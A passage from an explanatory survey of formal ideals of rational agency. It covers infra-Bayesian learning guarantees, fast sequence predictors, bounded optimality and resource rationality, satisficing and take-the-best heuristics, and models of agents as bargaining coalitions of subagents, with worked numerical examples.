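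The same idea helps with Matolcsi's alternating observations. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that the bad action loses a point and the good one loses nothing, whatever the observations are. That hypothesis is true in the alternating world, so an agent with low regret against it must almost always play the good action.

However regret is defined, an agent can't be guaranteed low regret if it may face traps, which are mistakes it can't undo. For example, one of two doors may lead to permanent misery, with nothing to show which. Choosing at random doesn't help, because whatever the odds, the agent loses at least half of the possible reward, on average, in one of the two possible worlds. Matolcsi considers this a serious limitation of both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, since the real world is full of traps, most notably death. The theorems therefore cover only sets of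 hypotheses in which the agent can recover from early mistakes. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses place the same limits on every round, so nothing the agent does can lower the reward it can guarantee itself in later rounds. A longer task counts as a single round, after which everything resets.

### Learning which guarantees hold

How fast regret can shrink depends on how much reward an agent must give up to tell its hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy measure this by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary hypotheses. Some hypotheses nearly agree with the agent's current predictions about the results of the actions it is likely to take. Its experience won't soon rule these out, so its actions should earn nearly as much as each of them guarantees. The coefficient measures how far the agent may fall short of these guarantees if it chooses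 its actions as well as possible.

A hypothesis counts only if it matches the predictions to within ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough predictions, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any fixed q less than 1.

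The predictions come from a market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. In their market, each hypothesis has its own bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. The algorithm keeps the bettors' total wealth constant, so the odds must come to agree with every true hypothesis.

The market's predictions can agree with a true hypothesis and still mislead the agent. For example, a slot machine might pay 0.8 on average while the market keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the true hypothesis that the machine pays at least 0.7, but it could lead the agent to choose the machine over a better option. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1, then with 99% probability the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds is at most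 about 470, or less than 0.05 a round.

Appel and Kosoy apply the method to tasks that come in episodes and have finitely many states, where a hypothesis limits what each action can lead to without fully determining it. Their regret bound grows as √T in the number of episodes T, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, that is 1,000 versus 10,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. The guarantee suits an agent too small to model its whole world, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its bound.

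### Predicting patterns cheaply

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) addresses computational demands separately, in a simpler setting where the learner only predicts. Kosoy looks for predictors that run fast, have a proven limit on their mistakes, and learn to predict rich families of patterned sequences. Solomonoff's predictor does not run fast, and deep learning has no such proven limit. Among sequences with no randomness, context-tree methods, like the one in MC-AIXI, often learn to predict only the periodic ones. Kosoy's methods come from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols.

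One of them, Lempel–Ziv Plurality, uses the idea behind common file compressors. It cuts a sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has already appeared. To predict the next symbol, it finds all earlier occurrences of the current piece and picks the symbol that followed them most often.

The Fibonacci word, for example, is built in stages that begin 0, 01, 010, 01001, 01001010, where each stage from the third on is the previous one followed by the one before that. After 0100101, the current piece is the final 1. Both earlier 1s were followed by 0, so the method correctly predicts 0. The piece is now 10, which was followed by 0 the first time it occurred and by 1 the second time. The next symbol is 0, so only the first occurrence still matches, and the method uses it to predict the next two symbols correctly before a new piece begins.

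Whenever the method makes a mistake inside a piece, at least half the voters are wrong and drop out. The method therefore makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes on a sequence of n symbols that form m pieces. The first million symbols of the Fibonacci word form only 29 pieces, so it makes at most about 600 mistakes on them. The method stores the pieces instead of the whole history, and can count votes without unpacking them.

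Other sequences are simple because a small machine can work out any symbol from the digits of its position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001…, the symbol at position t is 1 exactly when t has an odd number of 1s in binary. The machine needs only two states, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". Machines that read the digits from the left tend to produce repeated blocks, which Lempel–Ziv Plurality also handles. But those that read from the right tend to produce interleaved patterns, like two packs of cards shuffled together.

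*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives one method for machines that read from the right and another for sequences in which evenly spaced symbols copy earlier evenly spaced symbols. The second method covers far more sequences and runs in polynomial time, but Kosoy found no useful limit on its memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) recovers such a limit by allowing only nested interleavings, with the number of strands at each level chosen from a fixed list of R options.

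In the table, m is the size of the shortest description of the relevant kind. The bounds leave out constant factors and treat the alphabet, number base and list of options as fixed.

| What the description may use | Mistakes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A machine reading digits from the left | m log m (log n)² | m log m log n |
| Copies of earlier stretches | m log n | m log n |
| A machine reading digits from the right | m log m log n | m log n (log m + log n) |
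| Copies between evenly spaced symbols | m log n | no useful bound |
| Nested interleavings | m log m (log n)² | m (log m + log n) (log n)^R |

If m grows only as a power of log n, all of these methods except the fourth take total time nearly proportional to the length of the sequence. Kosoy does not know whether covering more sequences necessarily requires more memory, or whether better techniques would remove the trade-off.

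These guarantees are strong for exact patterns but useless for noisy ones. A million fair coin tosses break into roughly 50,000 pieces, and the bound for that many pieces allows more mistakes than there are tosses. Even if every second symbol is 0 and only the others are random, the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. A credal set can easily express "every second symbol is 0", but credal sets have no fast general algorithm. Kosoy's programme doesn't yet have a learner that can express such partial patterns and also run fast.

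### Pessimism and other objections

The most common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that planning for the worst case is a bad way to make decisions. One critic remarked that in the worst case they would have a stroke within seconds, and that they did not choose their policies for that case. Defenders answer that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. The agent has a prior over many credal sets and learns which ones hold. If it learns that a set holds which puts a low upper bound on the probability of a stroke, it can plan accordingly.

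This is a good answer for an agent with a long life and suitable hypotheses, but less good for a single decision. If the only choice is between one cent for certain and Ellsberg's bet on black, the agent takes the cent. The critic also noted that the true world may lie outside every credal set the agent considers. If it does, the worst case the agent computes is not the real one. The agent therefore still needs a weaker form of realizability. This is an improvement, because it is much easier to have a true hypothesis about part of the world than about all of it.

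The theory is also hard to learn. Appel and Kosoy now recommend that newcomers start with Gelb's introduction instead of their original posts, which use obsolete notation. Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism for about three months in a research fellowship, reported that Kosoy estimated only three people fully understood the original sequence. He advised newcomers to attempt the problems themselves before reading the sequence.

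Matolcsi's main criticism was that the theory's general guarantees are "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brings better ones closer. He also doubted that real minds come close enough to any such ideal for its details to matter. His example was Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when the evidence changed. He argued that British generals would not have predicted Napoleon's movements any better if they had known how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ. Kosoy expects the ideal to still offer useful insights into real systems that only roughly approximate it. Kosoy also hopes people will eventually build AI on principles they understand, but Matolcsi expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone managed that.

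## Bounded optimality, resource rationality and simple heuristics

AIXI and the logical inductor both need far more computation than any brain or computer has, so anyone who adopts one of them as an ideal must explain separately how real agents relate to it. Another approach builds limits on computation into the ideal. For a chess player with one minute left, the ideal is then the best use of that minute, even if finding the best possible move would take an hour.

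### The value of a computation

Metareasoning means deciding how much, and about what, to think before acting. In the standard theory, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990, a computation is an action that uses time or other resources and may improve a later choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states that Russell and Wefald define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the utility lost through all this thinking. An ideal metareasoner keeps performing the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, and then acts.

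Suppose a safe action is worth 10 and an uncertain one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. The uncertain action has an expected value of 9, so an agent that acts at once takes the safe one and gets 10. If the agent first works out what the uncertain action is worth, it gets 14 half the time and takes the safe 10 the other half, for an average of 12. The computation is worth doing if it reduces the payoff by less than 2. If the uncertain action could only be worth 4 or 9, the same computation would be worthless, because no result would change the choice.

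The theory also addresses Savage's complaint about wasteful calculation. Suppose the ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π is a 7 costs 12 cents. A bettor with a credence of 0.1 would turn it down. Computing the digit first gives a 10% chance of an 88-cent profit, so the computation is worth doing only if it costs less than 8.8 cents. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) notes that this closely resembles the Bayesian theory of the value of information, which concerns observations. But metareasoning needs credences like 0.1 in arithmetical claims, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow, and it doesn't explain where those credences come from.

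The exact value of a computation is usually intractable because it depends on every computation that might follow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, which counts only the improvement the agent would get by acting immediately afterwards. An agent that relies on this shortcut can stop too soon. Suppose the uncertain action is worth the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 1 or 6, and the safe action is still worth 10. Even if the agent checks one part and finds a 6, the expected total is only 9.5, so a single check never changes the choice and has no value under the shortcut. But a quarter of the time both parts are 6 and the total is 12, so an agent willing to check both gains 0.5 on average. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.1 and the agent makes the second one only after finding a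 6, checking reduces the payoff by 0.15 on average, so the agent should start checking.

### The best program for a given machine

Choosing computations takes time too. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore proposed judging whole programs instead of single decisions. For a machine M and a set of environments E, each with a probability, the bounded-optimal program is

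l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E),

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l. Slow thinking needs no separate penalty here, because V already reflects anything that goes wrong while the program is still running.

A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility over every possible way of responding to observations, including those that no program could produce in time. A chess program could find the right move by searching every line to the end, but it would run out of time long before it finished. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. Its memory can hold any of 2^67,108,864 programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score. The machine can therefore achieve bounded optimality by definition, although nobody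 knows which program does so.

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple mail sorter. The machine runs neural networks to read the postcode on each letter, and the slower networks are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best reading it has finished. Suppose a fast network takes 2 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The machine should run the fast network if letters always arrive 5 seconds apart, and the slow one if they always arrive 10 seconds apart.

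Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The fast network finishes in time for 80% of letters and, used alone, sorts 40% correctly. The slow network finishes in time for 40% and sorts 36% correctly. Running the fast network and then the slow one sorts 48% correctly, because the machine uses the fast reading for 60% of letters and the slow reading for 20%. In a simulation with 40 networks and letters arriving about every 10 seconds, Russell and Subramanian's best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The designers choose the sequence in advance, so the sorter doesn't have to work out how long to run.

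A slightly faster chip can change which program is best, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a fixed number k such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here kM is a machine k times faster than M, and V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n. In other words, a faster machine is all the program needs to match any rival in complex environments. Computer scientists allow themselves similar slack when they compare algorithms by how fast their running times grow.

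With this slack, a single program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. It matches a program designed for a 5-second deadline by the end of the 8-second stage, after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds of work. A machine four times faster completes this in 3.75 seconds. A speed-up of four is enough for every deadline, because the matching stage is less than twice as long as the deadline, and all the stages up to and including it take less than twice as long as that stage alone. The program needs a signal when the deadline arrives. If there is no deadline but each second of delay makes the answer less valuable, it needs a threshold for how good an answer must be before it stops.

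### The resource-rational formula

Bounded optimality has become a method for studying people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the ideal mind for a given brain as the biologically feasible mind with the highest expected utility over a lifetime. Since no researcher can optimise over a lifetime, they divide it into episodes and charge each decision for the time and effort it takes from the others. The resource-rational heuristic for one decision is

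h* = argmax_{h ∈ H_B} { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] },

where H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out and u(result) is the utility of the resulting judgement or choice. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t_h), the mental resources it ties up (ρ) and what those resources would be worth elsewhere (λ).

The bread distributor's choice illustrates the formula. Suppose the effort of computing every expected value is worth $1, and the effort of finding the best purchase for the most likely weather is worth 10 cents. This shortcut saves 90 cents of effort and never lowers the expected payoff by more than 75 cents, so it is the better method at every credence in rain. If the effort of the full calculation were worth 20 cents, the calculation would be worth doing only when the credence was between 0.5 and 0.58.

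Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives the general form as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U measures how well a program π performs and C is the cost of running it. If a theorist can list all the competing uses of a resource, they can leave out C and just exclude programs that exceed a budget. But time and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, have too many uses to list, so it is more practical to assume a constant cost per unit.

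### Paying for information

The price can also depend on how much information the agent processes. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with an agent's default behaviour, the probability p₀(x) that it would choose option x without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(x), and larger changes cost more. The agent maximises

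Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where the first sum is expected utility, the second measures the distance from the defaults, and β is larger for agents with more resources. The solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(βU(x)).

If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the defaults are equal and β is 2, the better option has a weight of e², or about 7.39, and the other has a weight of 1. The agent therefore chooses the better option 7.39/8.39, or about 88%, of the time. Choosing it every time would bring more utility, but not enough to justify the extra processing.

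| Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the default) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

An agent with a β of zero keeps to its defaults, and as β grows its choices approach those of an expected utility maximiser. Strong defaults can outweigh a moderate β. If an agent takes the better option only 10% of the time by default, a β of 2 raises this to 45%.

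The logarithm follows from three assumptions: the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, it is higher for less probable results, and the costs of successive steps add up. Ortega and Braun compare the narrowing to pushing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, which takes work proportional to −log p.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that produces such choices without ranking the options. The agent draws an option at random from its defaults and decides, partly by chance, whether to accept it, drawing again after each rejection. In the two-option example, it could always accept the better option and accept the worse one with probability e⁻², about 14%. It would then end up with the better option 88% of the time.

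The logarithmic measure greatly understates the work in a hard search when each draw takes the agent time. By this measure, finding a one-in-a-million option is only twice as much work as finding a one-in-a-thousand option, although it takes a thousand times as many draws.

### Can anyone find the best program?

Each of these definitions requires maximising something, and finding the maximum may take more effort than it saves. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Besides choosing an amount, this person can choose a method for choosing the amount, a method for choosing that method, and so on. Each level takes account of effort that the level below left out, but adds effort of its own. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), thinking optimally at one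 level always requires great effort one level up.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for the costs of its own reasoning. Instead of trying to, the agent in their model pursues its original goal until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. Its behaviour looks like a trade-off between utility and effort only to an outside observer.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that people rarely have to solve the problem themselves, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good heuristics for most decisions. This stops the regress just as the mail sorter's designers did, but it is an empirical claim. Icard cites work by Iris van Rooij, Patricia Rich and their colleagues, who argue that finding the best strategy is often as hard as the original task, and that evolution faces the same obstacle. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's heuristics will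 not be perfectly resource-rational, and consider it too early to say how close they come.

Icard and Thorstad both deny that a bounded agent must work its way up the levels. Icard treats V(π) as an outsider's measure of how well a program does, not as an instruction to maximise it, and the highest-scoring program may not deliberate at all. Thorstad treats each level as a separate problem with its own best answer, so how much to save is one question and how to decide that is another. A few levels up, the best answer is probably to do nothing, since thinking at that level would take a lot of effort and be unreliable. These replies defend bounded optimality as a standard for judging agents, but they offer little help to an agent that wants to know when to stop thinking.

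A program can also be optimal by luck. For a bet on the 87,653rd digit of π, the bounded-optimal program has the right answer built in and does no arithmetic, but its designer would need to know the digit to know that this program is the best one. To exclude such programs, we have to judge them on many problems, such as bets on any of the first trillion digits, which are too many for a small machine to store. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, similarly argues that success in a single case is largely luck, so we should judge a way of thinking by its results across an environment of similar problems. But the best program depends on which problems belong to the environment and how probable each one is, so the designer now has to choose a prior instead of the agent.

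Researchers can also choose the costs to fit the behaviour. If someone picks the better of two options 88% of the time, Ortega and Braun's formula fits with a β of 2. If the figure were 75%, a β of 1.1 would fit equally well. Researchers can test the theory only when the same β has to cover another case. For example, if the better option's utility doubled to 2, the formula with a β of 2 would predict that the person picks it 98% of the time. Icard considers this a severe limit on inventing costs to excuse any behaviour, which is true as long as researchers keep everything else fixed. Lieder and Griffiths's procedure lets researchers revise the assumed mental operations and their costs when predictions fail, so it is a productive way to generate models but a weak test of whether people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a methodological device, not a complete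 theory of cognition.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality replaced optimisation with satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level, considering options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. Thorstad describes someone who wants a hotel room for a conference that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. They book the first room that meets all four criteria. They may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for $149.

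Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The booking is rational by that test if satisficing was a sensible way to search. Thorstad thinks the search can be rational even if the booking is irrational, because the effort of searching counts against a method of search but not against a room. This view seems right, since it lets us call the room a poor choice without telling the guest to compare every hotel in the city. The philosopher Michael Slote imagines a home seller who sets a satisfactory price when a higher one would bring no extra trouble or delay. Thorstad's view also explains why this is a mistake, since the seller, unlike the hotel guest, saves nothing by satisficing.

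Satisficing can even be optimal. Suppose each room is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100 points, and each look at a room subtracts 2 points. The best policy is to take the first room worth at least 80. Someone holding a room worth exactly 80 has a 20% chance of finding a better one on the next look, and it would be better by 10 points on average, so the expected gain is 2 points, the same as the points lost by looking. If each look subtracted 8 points, the best aspiration level would be 60. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for some problems of this kind.

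But calculating the 80 requires knowing how the rooms vary, and a satisficer may not know this. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by deciding at some level to satisfice and think no further. Thorstad objects that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and a search order, and people often deliberate about both.

### Take-the-best and the case for ignoring information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a bolder claim for heuristics, that they can predict better than methods that use all the information, even when thinking is free. A well-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some scale, such as which of two cities has more people. It relies on cues, such as whether a city has a university:

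1. Rank the cues by validity. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when it distinguishes between two cities.
2. Go through the cues in that order until one distinguishes between the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours and ignore all the remaining cues. If no cue distinguishes between them, guess.

Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error into squared bias, variance and unavoidable noise, which explains how ignoring information can help. Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average estimate over all the samples it might have received. Variance is how much the estimates change from sample to sample.

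Suppose two shops sell an average of 102 and 98 loaves a day, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the distributor has two days of records from each. If the distributor estimates each shop's average separately, the estimates have no bias and a variance of 10²/2 = 50, so their expected squared error is 50. If the distributor averages all four days and uses the result for both shops, each estimate has a bias of 2, which adds 4 to the error, but the variance falls to 10²/4 = 25, for a total of 29. The distributor therefore predicts better by ignoring a real difference between the shops. With 50 days of records from each shop, the separate estimates have an error of 2 and the pooled estimate has an error of 5, so it is better to estimate the averages separately.

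Take-the-best can benefit in the same way. It doesn't estimate how the cues work in combination, so it has less to get wrong when data are scarce. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues, on 20 sets of real data on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the data used to fit them, regression judged about 77% of pairs correctly and take-the-best about 75%. When they fitted both methods to half of the data and tested them on the other half, regression dropped to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, and regression used 7.7.

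This is good evidence that a frugal rule can beat a respectable statistical method. It is weaker evidence against the Bayesian ideal, since ordinary regression doesn't use prior knowledge about which weights are plausible. An ideal Bayesian never expects free information to make its decisions worse, because it can always give the information no weight. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love constructed Bayesian models that behave like ordinary regression when the prior is weak and like simple heuristics when it is extremely strong. The models in between predicted best, so giving some information less weight worked better than ignoring it.

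Gigerenzer's school calls a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits its environment. Take-the-best suits environments where each cue matters more than all the weaker cues combined. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can't outweigh the first, so take-the-best and a full weighted sum always agree when a cue distinguishes the options. If the weights are 4, 3 and 3, the two weaker cues together can outweigh the strongest, and take-the-best may choose wrongly. Because every heuristic does badly in some environments, critics need to show, as Thorstad points out, that a heuristic often fails in the conditions for which its defenders recommend it, and a failure in the laboratory may not show that.

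### Heuristics as the product of thrift

Lieder and Griffiths reply to Gigerenzer and Simon that their own formula selects heuristics. It counts mental effort against a method and considers only methods that a brain can carry out, so it will almost always favour a simple heuristic over optimising in one's head. Icard adds that anyone who says a heuristic beats a Bayesian method in some environment is claiming that the heuristic has a higher V(π). Satisficing, which the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt jokingly described as constrained maximisation "with only constraints and no maximization", also fits this framework if every program that reaches the aspiration level gets the same score.

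This reply makes much of the dispute look verbal, but the two sides still disagree about method. Gigerenzer's school looks for the heuristics that people use and then studies where they work. Lieder and Griffiths object that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. They want to derive the answer from people's goals and limits, but this requires describing the problem correctly. Their formula assumes known outcomes and probabilities, which people seldom have, so they also offer a version that averages over the environments that might exist, given the agent's information. This version is more realistic, but the theorist must supply probabilities for whole environments. If those probabilities are wrong, the resulting heuristic may do worse than a rule found by trial and error.

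*Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)*, a post about Thorstad's book, gives two arguments for heuristics besides saving effort: nobody can be obliged to use a method that is beyond their abilities, and the simpler method is sometimes more accurate.

It is less clear whether a bounded standard should replace the unbounded ones. Thorstad leans towards replacing them. We don't have separate notions of rational action for people and for beings who can lift five-ton boulders, and Thorstad sees no better reason to have two notions of rational thought. Icard is more hesitant, because a chess player in a winning position has a decisive reason to play the winning move, however hard it is to find. Resource rationality also depends on the older ideal, because U(π), the measure of how well a program performs, is usually an expected utility. To determine which program is best for a machine, a theorist still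 has to specify which results are good and how probable they are.

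## Agents as coalitions or webs of partly consistent beliefs

People often want things that conflict, such as finishing a dissertation and having a free evening, and a single utility function may not explain both wishes. Some researchers therefore describe a mind as a group of subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals. The ideal of rational agency is then a good way for the subagents to make decisions together.

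### Adding utilities

The standard way to combine several expected utility maximisers into one comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in the 1950s that, under reasonable-looking conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, objected that such a sum doesn't guarantee any particular member a share. If Alice and Bob both value every cake equally, whoever has more weight gets all the cakes. With equal weights, the pair is indifferent to how the cakes are divided, so a tiny bribe can decide who gets them all.

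One reader replied that indifference can benefit both Alice and Bob. Suppose they have $12 each, and a coin toss decides whether a cake costs $1 for Alice and $2 for Bob or the reverse. If they spend their money separately, each gets 12 cakes or 6, an average of 9. If they pool it and buy only for the person whose cakes cost less, each gets 24 cakes half the time and none otherwise, an average of 12. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that pooling gives each a reason to lie about costs, and gives whoever loses the toss a reason to back out.

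### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant proposed multiplying utilities instead of adding them. A geometrically rational group chooses the option, or the lottery over options, with the highest value of

E[u₁]^w₁ × E[u₂]^w₂ × …,

where wᵢ is the weight of subagent i and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, this selects the same option as the plain product of expected utilities, which is the solution John Nash gave in 1950 for bargaining between two people.

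A group of two equally weighted subagents might score each option by multiplying their expected utilities. Suppose option A is worth 1 to the first subagent and 0 to the second, and option B is the reverse. Both options score 1 × 0 = 0. A fair coin flip between A and B gives each subagent an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the group strictly prefers the coin flip. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes, because the lottery's value is an average of theirs.

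This preference breaks the independence axiom. The group prefers the coin to A, so the axiom requires it to still prefer the coin when B replaces either choice with probability 0.5. But the coin then becomes a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B, which scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Option A becomes a fair coin between A and B, which scores 0.25, so the group's preference reverses.

Garrabrant's own example is a married couple deciding where to live. We can give them these utilities:

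| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If the choice is between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 and 8.8, and the product is 17.6. With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2.2 and 8.4, and the product is 18.48. So they plan on Atlanta, because the chance of California already gives Bob a high expected utility.

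If the offer falls through, a bookmaker might try to charge them a penny to switch to Boston. They refuse because Atlanta was Alice's share of a fair plan. Refusing protects them from exploitation, but it violates Gustafsson's separability principle.

One critic answered that a utility function can represent the couple if the outcomes record whether the offer came. That is true, but redefining outcomes this way can make almost any behaviour fit a utility function. Another critic thought that Bob should compensate Alice, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that adequate compensation may not be possible for a decision this big.

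*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* discusses the more basic difficulty of where to put the zero of each utility scale. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 10 changes no decision, but adding 10 to them does, because Boston as the fallback would then score 12 × 8.8 = 105.6 and beat Atlanta, at 12.2 × 8.4 = 102.48. In Nash's theory, zero is what each party would get without an agreement. The group must also exclude options that leave people worse off than that, since two losses of 3 would multiply to a positive score of 9. With three or more parties, it is unclear what "without an agreement" means, because two of them might still cooperate against the third.

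Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the logarithm applies to each subagent's expected utility and not to the utility of each outcome. The group is therefore not an ordinary expected utility maximiser when it chooses between lotteries, although *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* suggests that it is. Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies certain conditions on bargaining, but Garrabrant himself describes the wider theory as a collection of related ideas without much theoretical grounding.

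### Would the parts merge?

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that utility maximisers who share decisions will tend to turn themselves into a single maximiser. Suppose John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them will veto any swap between anchovy and another topping. As a pair, they have incomplete preferences, like the agents Thornley defended. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to rank anchovy equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, and so could not rank pepperoni above mushroom.

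John and David can both gain from a contract in which John allows swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David allows swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that, in every 100 pizzas, John's concession would turn 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and David's would turn 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. David would lose too many anchovy pizzas, so they draw lots and apply his concession with probability 1/2. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas then become pepperoni and the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same. A deal like this exists whenever the pair has a gap of this kind, so only preferences that fit a utility function are stable.

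Thornley showed that an agent with gaps can avoid certain losses, but according to the pizza argument it may still miss gains. That argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers and judge each swap without thinking ahead, and *Why Not Subagents?* presents it as a sketch for others to make rigorous. A critic added that drawing up contracts takes resources and that, as economists have proved, bargainers with private information sometimes fail to reach deals that would benefit both.

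A reader of Ngo's proposal made a more general argument for merging. A bargain is efficient if no other would make one party better off without making another worse off. If lotteries are allowed, every efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, so the parties could agree on the weights and build one agent that maximises that sum. This argument is correct for parties who know all their options and each other's utilities, but Ngo's proposal is for parties without that knowledge.

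### Markets, auctions and votes

Subagents that can't foresee every decision can still bargain over how to make decisions. Ngo argues that they would want an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each subagent does best by taking part honestly. A simple example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Ngo calls an agent organised by such procedures a coalitional agent, and proposes separate procedures for predictions, actions and values.

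A market makes the predictions, as in logical induction. A complicated plan works only if one subagent controls the whole body for a while, so Ngo suggests choosing actions through an auction, adapted from bounded inductive rationality. Subagents bid for control, and the winner receives the reward. A subagent that bids 12 for a plan that earns 8 loses 4, so it has no reason to exaggerate the plan's value.

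A market could never pay out on disagreements about values, because no later observation shows who was right. Ngo would instead have the subagents vote by random ballot, which draws one vote at random and adopts that voter's choice. Suppose the two subagents from the coin example discover a compromise worth 0.7 to each. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, so they gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. But if one secretly votes for its favourite, it expects 0.85 and the other expects only 0.35. The agreement therefore has to be binding. Ngo also concedes that subagents would gain by opening negotiations with extreme positions.

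Ngo hypothesises that expected utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often end up with an arrangement like this one. As support, Ngo cites a result by Andrew Critch in which maximisers with different beliefs agree to bet their influence over future decisions on whose predictions turn out right. There are theorems about logical induction and bounded inductive rationality, but no one has proved anything about the three mechanisms working together.

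### When every part gains

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves theorems about a simpler kind of coalition. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes the agent favours. This follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as predictions. An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occur. A coalition can combine its members' distributions by averaging them, or by raising each to the power of its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling the product to sum to 1.

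| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Average | Rescaled product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1's project | 16% | 1% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Subagent 2's project | 1% | 16% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| A shared project | 83% | 83% | 83% | 91.2% |

Each subagent in this example has a welfare of −0.49 when acting alone. This falls to −0.70 under the average. It rises to −0.45 under the product because the coalition pursues the shared project more often.

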